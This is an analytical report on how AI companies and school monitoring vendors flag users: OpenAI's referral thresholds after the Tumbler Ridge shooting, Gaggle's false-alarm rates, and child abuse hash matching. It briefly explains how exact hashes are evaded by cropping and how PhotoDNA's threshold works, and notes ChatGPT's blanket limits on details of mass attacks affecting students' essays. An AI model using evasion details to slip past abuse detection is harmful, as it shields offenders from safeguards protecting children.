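Anthropic renamed its own tool Anthropic Insights and opened it to outside researchers in a 2026 pilot. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The groups chose their own questions but received only totals and descriptions of conversation clusters. Anthropic also removed some details of how users had got around its safeguards.

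Before releasing the results, Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users. The researchers identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains that the audit assumed an attacker would work only from published material. Annamalai and colleagues object that this assumption excludes their attack.

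In the appendix, Anthropic also advises against using the clusters to measure how common a harm is. Its instructions tell Claude to prefer descriptions that clearly name harmful behaviour, and Claude tends to name a problem even when it is minor. For example, it can describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". If Claude is asked what went wrong in each conversation and can't answer "nothing", every conversation will end up in a cluster about a problem. Cluster sizes are also unreliable because two runs on the same data produce different clusters. To measure a rate, Anthropic recommends a classifier with fixed categories, but its error rates must again be known.

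Anthropic found such errors hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations behind the clusters. The outside researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could check Claude's answers against the text. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which contains less casual and creative use.

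## Tumbler Ridge and reports to the police

A company deciding whether to report a user to the police has to judge one person, often from text alone. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user over conversations about gun violence but decided not to tell the police. On 10 February 2026 that user, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, and then died by suicide. The victims were two relatives at home, and five students and a teacher at the local secondary school, where the attack also injured about 25 people.

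### What OpenAI knew in June 2025

OpenAI's fullest account is a letter that its vice president of global policy sent to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. O'Leary (2026) wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policy and whether the case warranted referral to the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking the policy but made no referral because it did not identify "credible and imminent planning".

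About a dozen employees reviewed the posts, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Van Dort cites in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, a legal analysis. Giansante writes in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap* that some of them thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company to alert Canadian police.

Plaintiffs suing OpenAI claim that its investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). The plaintiffs have given different accounts of who overruled the investigators. They blamed the company's leadership in general in an April complaint (Michigan Public, 2026), but in September complaints they blamed the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics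 under Chris Lehane. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision. In one complaint, the plaintiffs make the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", meaning that they believe it but do not know it first-hand.

OpenAI and the plaintiffs may disagree less about the reviewers' findings than it seems, because a threat can be credible without being imminent, and OpenAI's rule required both. The conversations would show how close the case came to meeting that rule, but nobody has published them. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia's government asked for them and OpenAI refused.

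After the ban, the user opened a second account and continued talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who return did not detect it. The company found the second account only after the shooter's name became public, and then shared it with the police. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town and said he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", as quoted in Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*.

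### Which steps failed

The detector correctly flagged the first account eight months before the attack. A more sensitive detector would have made no difference to that account and would have given reviewers more harmless conversations to read.

The failure to recognise the second account was technical. OpenAI says it did not know about the account. Its misuse detectors may have missed something and flagged nothing there, or they may have flagged conversations that nobody connected to the banned user, in which case OpenAI failed to combine evidence it already had.

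The main dispute is about the threshold for referral, which people set and apply. The ban made the decision whether to refer more important. OpenAI had judged the user dangerous enough to exclude, but it closed the account without telling anyone, and could then see any later warning signs only if it recognised the user's new account.

British Columbia argues in its lawsuit that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." A call might well have led officers to ask about guns in the home, but the call would have come eight months before the attack, and officers would have needed legal grounds to do more than ask. In May, according to Giansante, the authorities were still investigating the shooter's access to weapons and to mental health care. Without those findings, nobody can say how likely it is that a call would have stopped the attack.

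### Looser criteria for referral

In an earlier public statement, reported by Gizmodo, OpenAI said that reviewers could report a user they judged to be an imminent threat to others. O'Leary's letter describes more flexible criteria. A user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT, so reviewers no longer need to find all three in the text. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

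OpenAI's formal standard is much the same as before. In April 2026 the company still described it as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", but it has relaxed the evidence reviewers need to conclude that a user meets it. Investigators also rate the overall risk using "structured criteria", which OpenAI does not list.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today, so the new threshold is low enough to include that case. The statement doesn't indicate how many other accounts fall between the old and new thresholds, each of which could now lead to a police visit.

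According to the letter, the work with experts also dated back "several months", so OpenAI had apparently begun to revise its criteria before the attack. O'Leary doesn't mention any review of accounts banned under the old criteria. Such a review might have reached the Tumbler Ridge account in time. O'Leary did promise that OpenAI would improve its detection of returning users and periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems.

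### Why one missed attack cannot set the threshold

Most people who write about violence never commit any. They may be writing fiction, describing a fear or venting anger at an employer. The following illustration uses invented numbers, because nobody has published real ones. Suppose that reviewers examine 10,000 accounts a year whose users have written about violence in a worrying way, and that 10 of these users will go on to attack someone:

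| Referral rule | People referred | Future attackers referred | Others referred | Attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 4 | 96 | 6 |
| Looser | 1,000 | 8 | 992 | 2 |
| Refer everyone | 10,000 | 10 | 9,990 | 0 |

The looser rule reports four more attackers than the strict one, along with 896 more people who would never have attacked anyone, or 224 for each extra attacker. The last rule reports another two attackers, and about 4,500 more harmless people for each of them. Whether it is acceptable to report 224 harmless people in order to report one more attacker depends on what the police do. Many people would accept it to prevent a school shooting if an officer phones or visits to talk to the person, but it is much harder to accept if armed officers arrive expecting a gunman.

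Both the strict rule and the looser one miss some attackers. After any of these attacks, the public would learn that the company had reviewed the attacker's account and told nobody, and the company would face pressure to lower its threshold for reporting. The news would not cover the thousands of users who wrote something similar and never attacked anyone. Even a well-chosen rule would miss some attacks, so we can't tell from a missed attack whether the rule was too strict.

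To choose a threshold, a company needs outcomes for all the accounts its staff reviewed, whether or not it referred them. For referred users, the police could report whether they found a weapon, a plan or no danger. For the others, the police could supply the names of people who had committed serious attacks, and the company could check which of them had accounts and how many of those accounts it had flagged, reviewed and referred. This would give the recall of each step. OpenAI has one such data point from Tumbler Ridge, where it flagged and reviewed the attacker's account but did not refer it.

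Future attackers are so rare that a small random sample of unreferred users would probably contain none. Companies would have to follow all unreferred users or pool their cases over several years. An independent body would need to match users to police records, since giving the police a list of unreferred users would amount to referring them.

Successful referrals also complicate the data. If the police stop an attack, the person appears in the records as someone who never attacked anyone, just like a false positive. An evaluation would therefore have to count preparations, such as buying a gun or scouting a building, as well as attacks.

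### More than 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the company did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many users or conversations they came from. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not say how many accounts it had banned for violence.

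The number of referrals is more useful when compared with the number of accounts that reviewers considered for referral than with the number of users. If ChatGPT still had the 800 million weekly users it had a year earlier, 200 referrals would be one for every four million, but nearly all of those users never wrote anything that a reviewer would look at. If reviewers considered 250 accounts and referred 200, the threshold is low and the police receive most serious cases. If they considered 25,000, they did not refer more than 99% of them, and the total omits most of the important decisions.

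OpenAI also gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders cannot see how much the looser criteria increased referrals. Its first Community Safety Report, promised for early 2027, won't provide that comparison if it covers only the stated period of July to December 2026. OpenAI plans updates every six months and has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data", but it has not committed to publishing outcomes, countries or error rates. A later rise in referrals could reflect more violence, more users or a lower threshold.

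Referrals are separate from emergency requests, in which a government agency asks for a user's data because somebody's life may be in danger. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for January to June 2026. The figures for referrals and emergency requests cover different periods, but if those periods are typical, OpenAI alerts the authorities about dangerous users far more often than it receives emergency requests.

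The October announcement also introduced measures short of calling the police. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI closes a teenager's account over violence. Wrongly pausing an account harms a user much less than a mistaken referral to the police, so OpenAI can reasonably pause accounts on weaker evidence. But a dangerous person may then move to another chatbot, where OpenAI can't see their chats.

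Some of the new limits don't depend on any judgment about the user. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, even when it is available elsewhere online. It will also withhold practical information about weapons and security systems even from teenagers who show no sign of violent intent. These rules avoid singling anyone out, but they affect students writing essays about massacres.

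### Cases that reached the police

OpenAI wrote that its referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to news reports on two cases, including a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. A guilty plea or conviction in such a case is good evidence that the referral was justified. But a company that picks its own examples will naturally pick successful ones, so these cases don't show how often referrals are justified.

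The other case is still in dispute. A 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo allegedly spent two months talking to ChatGPT about plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. According to the report that Rijo summarises, OpenAI passed the information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty.

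The lawyer also objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the omission could matter a great deal, because a violent message reads differently if ChatGPT had just proposed a crime story or encouraged a confused person to go further. Without the replies, investigators are less able to judge a message than OpenAI's reviewers, who assess the surrounding exchange before they decide.

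Judging by the dates, the arrest happened around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made this referral before the quarter covered by its count. The case is therefore not direct evidence about the 200 referrals that OpenAI announced alongside it.

Anthropic appears to follow similar steps. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, relays a local television report about a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, who allegedly told Claude she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, an employee read it and judged the threat credible, and the company informed the local police, who arrested her. She is charged with making a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony.

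The sheriff said that she admitted to using Claude like a "diary". This raises the question of whether someone who writes to a chatbot, perhaps unaware that anyone else can read it, is threatening anybody. People sometimes record real plans in diaries, so her admission doesn't show that she was harmless. A referral is meant to prevent violence, but a prosecution for the words themselves punishes the user even if no attack was ever likely. Counting every arrest as a correct referral would overlook this difference.

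### The case for a duty to report

AI companies now decide for themselves when to call the police. Giansante argues that this leaves them publicly unaccountable for bad decisions. By contrast, banks must report transactions that may involve money laundering or terrorist financing, and health professionals have reporting duties when a patient poses a serious threat. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining the safety systems are "the same people who make money from it".

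The best-known precedent is the therapist's duty to warn. In 1969 a patient at the University of California told a psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and two months later he did. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who finds, or should find, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, even if this means breaking confidentiality. An AI company whose staff have concluded that a user is dangerous also has information that the potential victims lack, and it can warn them with little difficulty.

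The comparison has limits because a therapist has met the patient, can ask further questions and usually knows who is in danger, while a reviewer at OpenAI has only a transcript. The reviewer may not know the user's real name, whether the story is fiction or whom to warn. In the California case, the psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go, but nobody warned the woman. A report helps only if the people who receive it can assess the danger and act on it.

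Van Dort proposes adapting the US law on child exploitation to violent threats. That law requires online services to report child exploitation material to a national tipline once they know about it, with fines of up to $850,000 for the largest services, but it doesn't require them to search for it. Companies would use a similar tipline to report what their algorithms flag as a serious danger, and independent experts would decide whether to involve the police. In February, Canadian ministers discussed a related idea with OpenAI, under which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations.

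Independent experts would have no commercial reason to protect the company, and they could apply one standard to every provider. But most automated flags are wrong when misuse is rare, so if companies sent every flag, a public body would hold thousands of innocent people's private conversations. If companies instead sent only the cases their own reviewers found serious, the experts would see far fewer innocent people's conversations, but each company's private threshold would again decide which cases they saw.

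### The case against

OpenAI has warned that a referral can send police to the home of someone who has broken no law. Van Dort accepts the risk and notes that a startled person may react in a way that escalates the encounter. The danger is greater for users in a mental health crisis, who may write about violence and also respond badly to armed officers. Expert screening would reduce these visits but can't eliminate them.

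A legal duty could also lead companies to report far too much, as critics say it has led banks to do with suspicious payments. Suppose a company faced a fine of $850,000 for each attacker it had reviewed and failed to report, and no penalty for a mistaken report. A user with a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking someone would carry an expected fine of $850. Filing a report would probably cost less than that, so the company would save money by reporting everybody in the illustration, including the 9,990 who would never attack anyone. The police would have to find the 10 attackers among 10,000 reports, with no more information than the reviewers had.

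Lawmakers could weaken this incentive by fining companies only for ignoring their own reviewers' findings, or by auditing a sample of harmless reports as well as missed attacks. Under the first option, however, a company could avoid fines by reviewing fewer accounts or discouraging staff from writing down their conclusions.

The third objection to a duty to report is that it would make users less candid. Someone who has violent thoughts but no intention of acting on them may find it easier to tell a chatbot than a person, and the chatbot can point them towards help. If users expect a police report, some will stop writing about such thoughts, and those who are planning an attack may switch to a model that nobody monitors. Companies could therefore detect fewer dangerous people. It is uncertain how many users would react this way. OpenAI and Anthropic already report users voluntarily, which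 may have some of the same effects, so a legal duty would be responsible only for any additional effect.

The effect of a reporting duty also depends on its wording. By OpenAI's account, a law requiring companies to report threats they judged credible and imminent would not have covered the Tumbler Ridge case. Van Dort concedes that a reporting law might not resolve cases like this one. If the plaintiffs' account is right, a law requiring a report whenever trained investigators recommended one would have covered the case.

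### Law and litigation

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally bars online services from giving the contents of users' communications to the government. An exception permits, but does not require, disclosure when a company believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires it "without delay". OpenAI's policy on government requests uses nearly the same test (OpenAI, 2026). The legal exception may limit how far a company can loosen its criteria for reporting users, because a vague worry about a user is hard to describe as an emergency.

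Canada's federal privacy law likewise allows but does not require companies to disclose personal information in an emergency. Van Dort concludes that OpenAI broke no Canadian reporting law by not making a report, and would have broken no US one if the events had happened there. The European Union's Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires online platforms to tell the authorities promptly about content that suggests a serious threat to life or safety, although it is unsettled how far the Act covers ordinary chats with ChatGPT.

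In the July 2026 commentary *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, the Canadian lawyer Lee reported that the federal government had introduced an online harms bill that touched on chatbots. Lee considered the bill slower and broader than the problem required. Ujjal Dosanjh, a former attorney general of British Columbia, wanted the province to make reporting such threats mandatory, and Lee thought it could do so in a single legislative session.

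The parents of a wounded girl sued OpenAI in March, as the Associated Press (2026) reported, and seven families filed suits in California in April. Thirty more people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued in San Francisco on 2 September. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the company for these new cases, saying it had walked away from mediation. The province announced its own suit in San Francisco on 21 September. It wants OpenAI to pay public costs such as building a replacement school, an approach modelled on its litigation against opioid manufacturers.

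Under Canadian law, someone who creates or controls a danger can have a duty to warn the people at risk. But as of July, no Canadian court had decided whether a technology company owes this duty when it identifies a threatening user, or whether the lack of a warning caused the resulting harm. The plaintiffs must persuade a court on both points, and the second depends on what the police would have done if called in June 2025.

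The parties also disagree about where to hold the trial. In mid-September OpenAI asked the San Francisco court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. It said the claims concern the province's police, schools, firearms rules and mental health care, and that many witnesses and records are there. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, answered that OpenAI decided in the United States not to report. The choice of court could greatly affect any payment. The families' lawyers told GX94, a Canadian radio station, that the largest punitive award in Canadian history was $1.5 million and that the estates of murdered children cannot claim damages from OpenAI in British Columbia.

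## School software that scans students' writing

Many American schools run automated detectors over what their students write. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, a review of the companies that sell the software, cites a survey in which nine in ten secondary school teachers said their schools monitor students online. In Lawrence, Kansas, school officials recorded which alerts were false alarms, and journalists obtained the data. AI providers rarely publish this information about their own flags.

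### How an alert reaches a school

The Lawrence school district began using a product called Gaggle in November 2023. Gaggle scans the Google or Microsoft accounts that schools give their students, including emails, documents and calendar entries, according to a Washington Post story reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Company reviewers read what the software flags and discard the false alarms they recognise.

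They send the rest to the school at one of two levels, which the district defined in its reply to Budington's records request, *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497*. "Questionable Content" is worrying but shows no immediate threat, such as cyberbullying, a violent story or a mention of suicide without signs of imminent danger. A "Possible Student Situation" suggests an imminent threat to the student or others, and Gaggle contacts an administrator immediately.

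Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025) gives national totals for the 2024–25 school year:

| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Items scanned | 6.9 billion | |
| Items reviewed by a person | 8.7 million | 0.13% |
| Incidents sent to schools | 482,203 | 5.5% |
| Emergency phone calls | 26,855 | 5.6% |
| "Lives saved", by Gaggle's count | 1,088 | 4.1% |

Many competitors don't have people review what their software flags. Of the companies covered in UC San Diego's *Study Finds That School-Based Online Surveillance Companies Monitor Students 24/7*, 71% use AI to flag students' activity, but only 43% have human review teams. The study also found that 29% give students risk scores and 36% claim to monitor students' own phones and computers.

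Researchers who had studied the software for the research institute RAND wrote in an essay for Time that many schools automatically send suicide alerts to local police on weekends and holidays, when no staff are available to read them.

### The Lawrence figures

Over ten months, Gaggle alerted the Lawrence district to more than 1,200 incidents, and officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, according to an Associated Press analysis of the district's records in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025). Gaggle's precision was therefore slightly above a third, with more than 400 alerts that officials did not dismiss.

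Homework caused more than 200 of the false alerts, or about a quarter of them. Gaggle also flagged a student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". It flagged a photography class's pictures as nudity and deleted them from the students' accounts, and the school called the students to the principal's office. Some students had copies on their own devices, which showed that the software was wrong. District officials said they later changed Gaggle's settings to reduce false alerts.

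Even after Gaggle's reviewers discard most of what the software flags, precision is only one-third. A reviewer who sees a violent passage in a student's document may not know that a teacher assigned a story about war. The low base rate also reduces precision, because even rare errors can outnumber real problems. If schools elsewhere would also dismiss two-thirds of their alerts, about 320,000 of Gaggle's 482,203 incidents were false, or only about one for every 21,000 items scanned.

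The figure of one-third also depends on what counts as a correct alert. Gaggle's lower level includes pornography and graphic stories, so an official could reasonably treat an alert as a real issue when nobody was in danger. The Lawrence Journal-World reported that only nine of the first 188 alerts in Lawrence were at the urgent level. At that rate, about 57 of 1,200 alerts would be urgent. Even if all 57 were correct, fewer than 5% of alerts would have concerned an imminent threat.

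An investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press, republished by Value the Markets as *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, found that nearly 2,200 students in the Vancouver, Washington, school district were the subject of a Gaggle alert within a year. That was about 10% of the district's students. At its arts school the share was about one in four, probably because students there write more fiction and make more art. One student there had to see the principal over a short story with a mildly violent scene. A counsellor at another school in the district defended such meetings as a chance to get to know students she might not otherwise have met.

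### Missed students and unknown outcomes

Lawrence's officials judged only the alerts they received, so their figures don't measure recall. A student in danger may write about it on a personal phone, use words the software doesn't recognise, or write nothing. The RAND researchers reported in 2024 that no study had followed up flagged students to see whether they were at risk, or examined how many at-risk students the software had missed.

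A school district could estimate part of its software's recall, because it knows its students by name. For example, it could check how many of the students who needed treatment after harming themselves had triggered an alert beforehand. Such cases are rare, so districts would probably have to pool their data.

It is also unknown how many of the roughly 400 remaining alerts changed what happened to a student. An alert about a suicidal student is correct even if a counsellor is already helping, but it prevents harm only if it leads somebody to act sooner or differently.

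Budington asked the district for any audit of Gaggle's effectiveness or bias, and the district replied that it had none. The only possible evidence of effectiveness it could offer was a count of the alerts it had received, by category, which would also rise if the software raised more false alarms. The district forwarded the request to Gaggle, which declined to answer fully because doing so might disclose intellectual property.

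### Harm from false and correct alerts

In August 2023 a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with classmates through her school account. They had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle, the school's monitoring software, flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. According to her family's lawsuit, officers strip-searched her and she could not speak to her parents until the next day. A court later confined her to her home for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required a psychological evaluation.

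Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school had misused the product, which is meant to help staff intervene before a problem reaches the police. He wished the school had treated the joke as "a teachable moment". But a Tennessee law passed that year requires schools to tell the police immediately about any threat of mass violence against a school, so staff may have felt they had little choice. The software had correctly found threatening words, and the serious harm came from how adults responded.

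In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. These led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under a state law on mental health evaluations, or about one for every seven alerts. Some of those students may have been in great danger. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the civil rights group Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember such an evaluation as traumatic and damaging.

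Even an accurate alert can harm students by revealing things they had chosen not to tell adults. In Vancouver, alerts may have revealed the sexuality or gender identity of at least six students to school officials, according to Newsday. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate reported that an alert about self-harm led to a student being outed to their family.

The stored alerts created a further risk. When reporters requested records from Vancouver's schools, the schools inadvertently gave them access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents. The Independent reported that the documents had no password or firewall, so anyone with the link could have read them.

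False alarms also take up adults' time and can disrupt a whole school. The leader of the Lawrence school district apologised to staff for the number of alerts, some of which interrupted their personal time without needing urgent action. One alert about a student's email led administrators to lock down a high school for about eight minutes before they found there was no threat, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *School district’s new AI-based threat detection system triggers brief lockdown*.

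### Evidence that the software saves lives

Schools have described alerts that seem to have prevented harm. In a letter to US senators, Gaggle (2021) quoted an official in Keene, Texas, who rushed to school after an alert to find a phone number for a girl's parents. The girl was about to swallow a bottle of pills when her mother, who had not known how much she was struggling, reached her. Lawrence officials say the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. These accounts are good evidence that some alerts are valuable, but they cannot show how many are.

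Gaggle's total of 1,088 lives saved is much weaker evidence. According to *Privacy Group Cautions Schools on Technology That Flags Children at Risk* (Herold, 2021), the company counted a life as saved if a district reported it or if the student had a "clear and definitive" plan. Some students with a plan would have told a friend, changed their minds or survived, so the count probably overstates the deaths prevented.

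In its reply to Budington, Gaggle cited a survey in which school staff credited monitoring software with preventing a median of one suicide for every 200 students over two years. Polk County has more than 100,000 students, so at that rate the software would prevent more than 500 suicides there in two years. That is more than the total number of Gaggle alerts the district's safety programme received in four years.

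GoGuardian, which sells a similar product called Beacon, points to the schools of Neosho, Missouri. They lost an average of two students a year to suicide before adopting Beacon and have since reported none for several years, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*. GoGuardian (2025) describes the earlier rate as 30 times the national average. At the average rate, Neosho would have about one student suicide every 15 years, so four years without any would be normal. Beacon may have helped, but districts that adopt new measures after an exceptionally bad period often see fewer deaths anyway.

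The best comparison so far is a 2025 preprint, *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, which compared 65 counties where schools had used Beacon continuously with 1,236 other counties. Youth suicide rates in the two groups were similar before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties. The gap remained significant after adjustment for population and region.

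Similar rates beforehand make the comparison more credible, but schools chose whether to buy Beacon. Schools that bought it may also have hired counsellors or recovered from the pandemic differently. The data cover whole counties, including young people whose schools did not use the software. If Beacon covered half of a county's young people and had no effect on the rest, it would have had to cut suicides among those it covered by about 53% to explain the entire gap. The study describes its support for a causal claim as limited. GoGuardian (2025) repeated that warning in May, but by September the company was listing the result as part of Beacon's "proven track record". The footnote in the May publication begins "We analyzed", which suggests that the company took part in the research.

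RAND's review, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024), found that little is understood about how these programs work and whether they help or harm students. School staff interviewed for the review described students at imminent risk whom other prevention programmes would have missed. K-12 Dive reported that RAND therefore considered monitoring potentially useful, despite concerns about privacy and the lack of research on accuracy.

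### The students' lawsuit

Student journalists in Lawrence objected early on that Gaggle could expose their confidential reporting material. In April 2024, administrators agreed to exempt them. The students say the district never honoured the agreement. On 1 August 2025, nine current and former students sued the district in federal court.

They argue that scanning every student's account without suspicion violates the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars unreasonable searches, and that removing their work violates the First, which protects speech and the press. The district responded that the flagged material was not protected speech and that the software "merely flagged" it, according to the Lawrence Journal-World. The photography students' deleted pictures seem to contradict the claim that the software only flagged material.

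During the case, the district replaced Gaggle with ManagedMethods without an announcement or a school board vote. The new product can also track web browsing and appears to use no human reviewers, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence schools no longer using Gaggle* (2025). If so, district staff now have to catch the false alarms that Gaggle's reviewers used to discard, and the earlier precision figure doesn't apply to the new system.

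The district argued that the switch should end the case. In April 2026 Judge Kathryn Vratil disagreed, writing that the district had not "ceased or altered" the behaviour the students were challenging. She let the constitutional claims against the district continue, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*. She removed the school board and two administrators from the case. She also dismissed the claims of students who had graduated, because the district no longer monitors them.

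The students' clearest win so far concerns public records. They had asked for contracts and messages about the switch, and the district wanted almost $13,000 to process the requests. Vratil found that the district had not acted in good faith when it delayed its response. In July she ordered it to pay about $113,000 in legal fees and costs, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees* (2026). The court has not decided whether the scanning itself is constitutional. A jury trial is set for January 2027, according to Schneider's *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (2026).

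### Schools and chatbot providers

A school can check an alert in ways that an AI provider cannot. Its staff can ask a teacher whether a violent passage was homework, talk to the student the same day or phone a parent. A provider's reviewers have little beyond the text, so they would find it harder to recognise the 200 homework alerts in Lawrence as false. If they refer a case to the police, an officer visiting the person's home may be the first to check the facts.

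People who know the situation can also produce far better reports than software, because somebody who reports a friend usually knows whether the friend was joking. Colorado runs a tip line for concerns about students, and the Colorado Attorney General's *February Report 2026* (2026) classed 97.7% of that school year's reports as valid and the rest as false or misuse of the line. "Valid" is an easier standard than danger to a child, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Lawrence's one-third.

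Gaggle's precision in Lawrence is a poor guide to the precision of monitoring any chatbot. Gaggle looks for many problems, some of them minor, so the base rate of what it counts as an issue is higher than it would be for a provider looking only for planned violence, which is much rarer. Students may also tell a chatbot things they would never put in a school essay, particularly at Lawrence High, where they ask each other "Will this get Gaggled?" before they write. GoGuardian extended Beacon to students' AI chats in September 2025, so schools may now receive alerts about those as well.

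A chatbot has one advantage over software that scans documents: it can ask users what they meant. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a school chatbot that responds to a possible danger sign by asking the student whether it has understood correctly. If the student says yes, it asks about severity, suggests a crisis line and alerts school staff. If the student says no, a clinician reads the chat within 24 hours to check that the flag was false. The question can clear up a misunderstanding before anyone calls the police, but a student who wants to hide a plan can also say no, and the clinician must then judge from the text alone.

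## Child abuse scanning and Meta's moderation thresholds

Gaggle deleted the Lawrence photography students' work because its software misclassified the pictures. For images of child sexual abuse, companies have a far more accurate method, but it recognises only images that somebody has already confirmed as abuse. To find new images, companies need a classifier, which makes many more mistakes.

### Fingerprints and classifiers

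In hash matching, analysts confirm that an image shows child sexual abuse, then add its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file, to a database that companies share. A company calculates the hash of each uploaded file and looks for it in the database, so its software doesn't need to interpret the image.

An exact hash, such as MD5, changes completely if a single pixel changes. Its matches are almost never wrong, but an offender can avoid a match by cropping the picture slightly. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft helped to develop, tolerates small changes. It shrinks the picture, converts it to greyscale, divides it into a grid and records how the brightness varies within each square. An altered copy produces nearly the same numbers, and the software reports a match if the difference is below a threshold. A higher threshold catches more altered copies but also matches more unrelated pictures.

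Neither kind of hash can find an image that nobody has already confirmed as abuse, and new images are the most likely to show a child who is still being abused. To find them, companies use classifiers that estimate from the picture itself whether it shows abuse. Other classifiers search messages for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to sexually abuse them. These systems have to assess age, context and purpose, so they can wrongly flag a family's bath-time photo or two teenagers flirting.

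Companies that scan private messages in the European Union have to report their errors. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) compiles what they submitted:

| Company | What it measured | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Hash matches that human reviewers did not confirm | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) |
| Yubo | Flags for new images or grooming on which moderators took no action | 20% | 13% |
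| Meta | Items it acted on and later restored | 0.32% | 0.12% |

The first two rows are shares of flags, not false-positive rates. They imply that, before human review, precision in 2024 was 99.5% for Google's hash matching and 87% for Yubo's classifiers. Yubo is a French social app popular with teenagers. Sexual approaches to children are probably more common there than on most services, so the same classifiers would have lower precision on ordinary email.

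Meta's figure includes only the mistakes it later reversed. In 2024 users appealed about 76,900 of its 1.5 million decisions and won about 1,800 times. Nobody knows how many of the other 1.4 million were wrong. Anthropic's figures on bans have the same gap. LinkedIn reported an error rate of 0% based on no cases, and Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate one.

A detector that scans everything has to be very accurate, as Microsoft's volume shows. In 2024 Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide and identified about 26,000 as abuse material, or one in 370,000. If its matches were wrong at the same rate as Google's, about 140 of them were mistakes, or one per 68 million items processed. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the same items would produce 9.6 million false flags.

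### Reports from AI companies

US companies must report the child abuse material they know about to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit organisation that passes reports on to the police. Anthropic made 15,079 such reports in the first half of 2026:

| Source | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hash matching | 12,614 | 83.7% |
| Classifier for new material | 2,018 | 13.4% |
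| Grooming, trafficking or imminent risk to a child | 193 | 1.3% |
| In the total but in no category | 254 | 1.7% |

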